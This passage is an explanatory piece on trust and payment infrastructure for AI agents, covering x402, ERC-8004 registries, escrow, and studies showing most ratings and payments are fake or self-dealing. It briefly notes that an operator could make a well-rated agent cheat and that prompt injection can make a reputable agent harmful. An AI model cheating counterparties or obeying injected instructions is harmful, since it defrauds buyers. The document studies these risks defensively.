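These figures depend on records changing very slowly, so that an agent that cheats and starts again remains a small trader. If it could rebuild a good record in a few weeks, cheating would be more attractive. The calculation also applies to the person or company behind the agent. A model might never decide to steal on its own, but its operator could use it to build a good record and then change its instructions to make it cheat.

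### What developers are building

Several groups are building systems to let agents pay and assess strangers. Many use blockchains, which are shared public ledgers that no single company has to control. Anyone can usually open a blockchain account without giving a name.

The payment protocol x402 uses an old web status code, 402 ("Payment Required"). When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and a company called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and covers the transaction fee. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 and that a foundation under the Linux Foundation took over its governance in April 2026.

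ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, covers trust. It has been in use since January 2026 and defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The identity is a transferable token, so an owner can sell an agent's name along with its record.
- The reputation registry stores feedback, consisting of a number and optional labels. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner or operator.
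- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a checker with money at stake could run the job again, or secure hardware could confirm which program ran.

ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, adds escrow. A client deposits the payment, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the agent gets the money or the client gets it back. This protects the client from an agent that disappears, but both sides have to trust the evaluator.

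Card networks and web companies are working on the separate problem of how a shop can tell a legitimate shopping agent from an unknown bot. With Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, a program signs its requests and the website checks the signature against a published key. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses similar signatures to let a shop check whether Visa has approved an agent and whether it is there to browse or to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents restricted substitutes for a customer's card number. These schemes could resolve Amazon's complaint that shopping agents don't identify themselves. They don't show whether an agent will choose well, and Amazon could still block it.

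### How much of the activity is real?

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating under ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found about 155,000 ratings and 173,473 registered agents, most of which seem to have been placeholders. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that the number of registered identities had passed 550,000 by October.

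| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Have a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost to push a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

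Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, since a currency exchange may also fund many unrelated customers, so the flagged shares could be too high. But other evidence also suggests fraud. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, and one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

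The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but few agents have enough ratings for the limit to help much. If an agent has four ratings that average 88, one more rating of 100 raises the average above 90.

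Reviewers don't all use the same scale either. Some Ethereum users rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100, both under the label "review". The ART competition and the OASIS draft also lacked a common scale.

ERC-8004's specification does warn against averaging everyone's ratings. The design relies on users to choose which reviewers to count, and on other companies to build better scores from the raw data. Some companies have started, but the services it needs to rate reviewers did not yet exist in May. Nor had anyone deployed the validation registry on any of the three blockchains. Xiong and colleagues did not establish that false ratings had caused financial losses, and there was usually little to steal. On Base, where they could match payments to agents, the median agent had received $0.70.

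Payment counts are just as hard to interpret. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base over 280 days to June 2026. The payments were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. The researchers sorted them by whether the money had reached anyone new:

- 21% were fictitious, because an account paid itself or the money went round a closed group of accounts. These made up 54% of the total value.
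- 64% were between accounts linked by a common source of funds or similar signs. Some of these may be a company's legitimate internal bookkeeping.
- 15% went to an account with no known link to the payer.

At most $20.3 million could have been independent trade, and only about $188,000 can be shown to have gone to a service listed in x402's main catalogue. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) used a shorter list of facilitators and counted 11.64 million payments on Base, worth $639,049. The totals depend on how researchers identify x402 payments, but neither study shows a large market.

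Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting feedback only from reviewers who can prove that they paid the agent or gave it a task. eBay had a similar rule, but it would help less with language-model agents. A cheat can pay itself through a second account, and the facilitator covers the fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Requiring proof of payment would therefore deter few cheats unless the market also charged a real fee or limited how much influence one principal could have.

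### Limiting losses instead of predicting honesty

AgentValve caps how much fake identities can steal. Each agent grants others a limited amount of trust, measured in money. A payment can go ahead only if a chain of trust from payer to seller has enough unused capacity. The payment reserves that capacity until the payer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases it, while bad feedback uses it up.

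Suppose honest agents have extended $10 of trust to each of two accounts run by a cheat. The cheat can create 10,000 more accounts that all vouch for one another, but every payment from an honest agent still has to pass through one of the original two links, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any time. False praise can't raise this limit, though the cheat can earn more trust by doing honest work first.

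Like EigenTrust, the system needs some agents that are trusted from the start. A newcomer must pay one of them for its first link. Approving a payment also costs 4 to 21 cents, which is too much for most x402 payments but reasonable for a $450 order of plums.

### Proof, stakes and constraints

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong, 2025) compares six bases for trusting an agent and concludes that none is enough by itself. The table applies each one to the order for 50 boxes of plums.

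| Basis for trust | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The seller's agent card promises reliable delivery | Any agent can publish one |
| Brief | A growers' association certifies that the seller is a real farm | A real farm can still deliver late |
| Reputation | Past buyers rate the seller | Ratings can be fake, and the agent may have changed |
| Stake | The seller forfeits $450 if it doesn't deliver | Someone must judge the case, and the deposit ties up money |
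| Proof | Secure hardware confirms which program handled the order | It can't confirm that the plums are ripe |
| Constraint | The buyer's agent can't spend more than $450 or pay before delivery | It doesn't help the agent find a good seller |

Hu and Rong recommend proof and stakes for actions that could do serious harm, with reputation as an additional signal. One reason, specific to language models, is that prompt injection can make an agent with an excellent record harmful without warning.

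Secure hardware could partly solve the problem of agents that change overnight by proving exactly which model and instructions an agent is using. A rating could then belong to that version, and a new version could start with less trust. Such proof is much more useful for data, computing and other digital services, which account for most x402 payments, than for physical goods such as fruit. For physical goods, constraints such as a spending limit enforced in code seem more practical.

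### Should every agent have a named principal?

Attaching the reputation record to an agent's principal would solve more of these problems than any improvement to the score. If a company's 1,000 agents share one record, the company can't escape a complaint by renaming an agent or replacing its model. A market can also limit how much influence each company has over ratings, as Xiong and colleagues propose. If an agent breaks a promise, the buyer knows whom to sue. Someone could still set up a new company for each fraud, but that takes more time and money than opening a blockchain account.

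There are good reasons not to require verified identities everywhere. An agent tied to a verified person could leave a record of everything they read, buy and ask about, and a leak would expose all of it. Some honest people lack the necessary documents, and a hobbyist with a useful service may not want to register a business. Whoever checks identities also gains the power to exclude competitors. A permanent pseudonym like the one Friedman and Resnick proposed would protect privacy better, but someone would still have to make sure each person gets only one.

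The case for identifying sellers is strongest when a seller holds a lot of other people's money or can cause harm that a refund won't repair. It is weak for a 32-cent payment for data, because a buyer's agent can risk that much on a stranger, check the data and go elsewhere if it's bad. An identity check could easily cost more than the loss it prevents.
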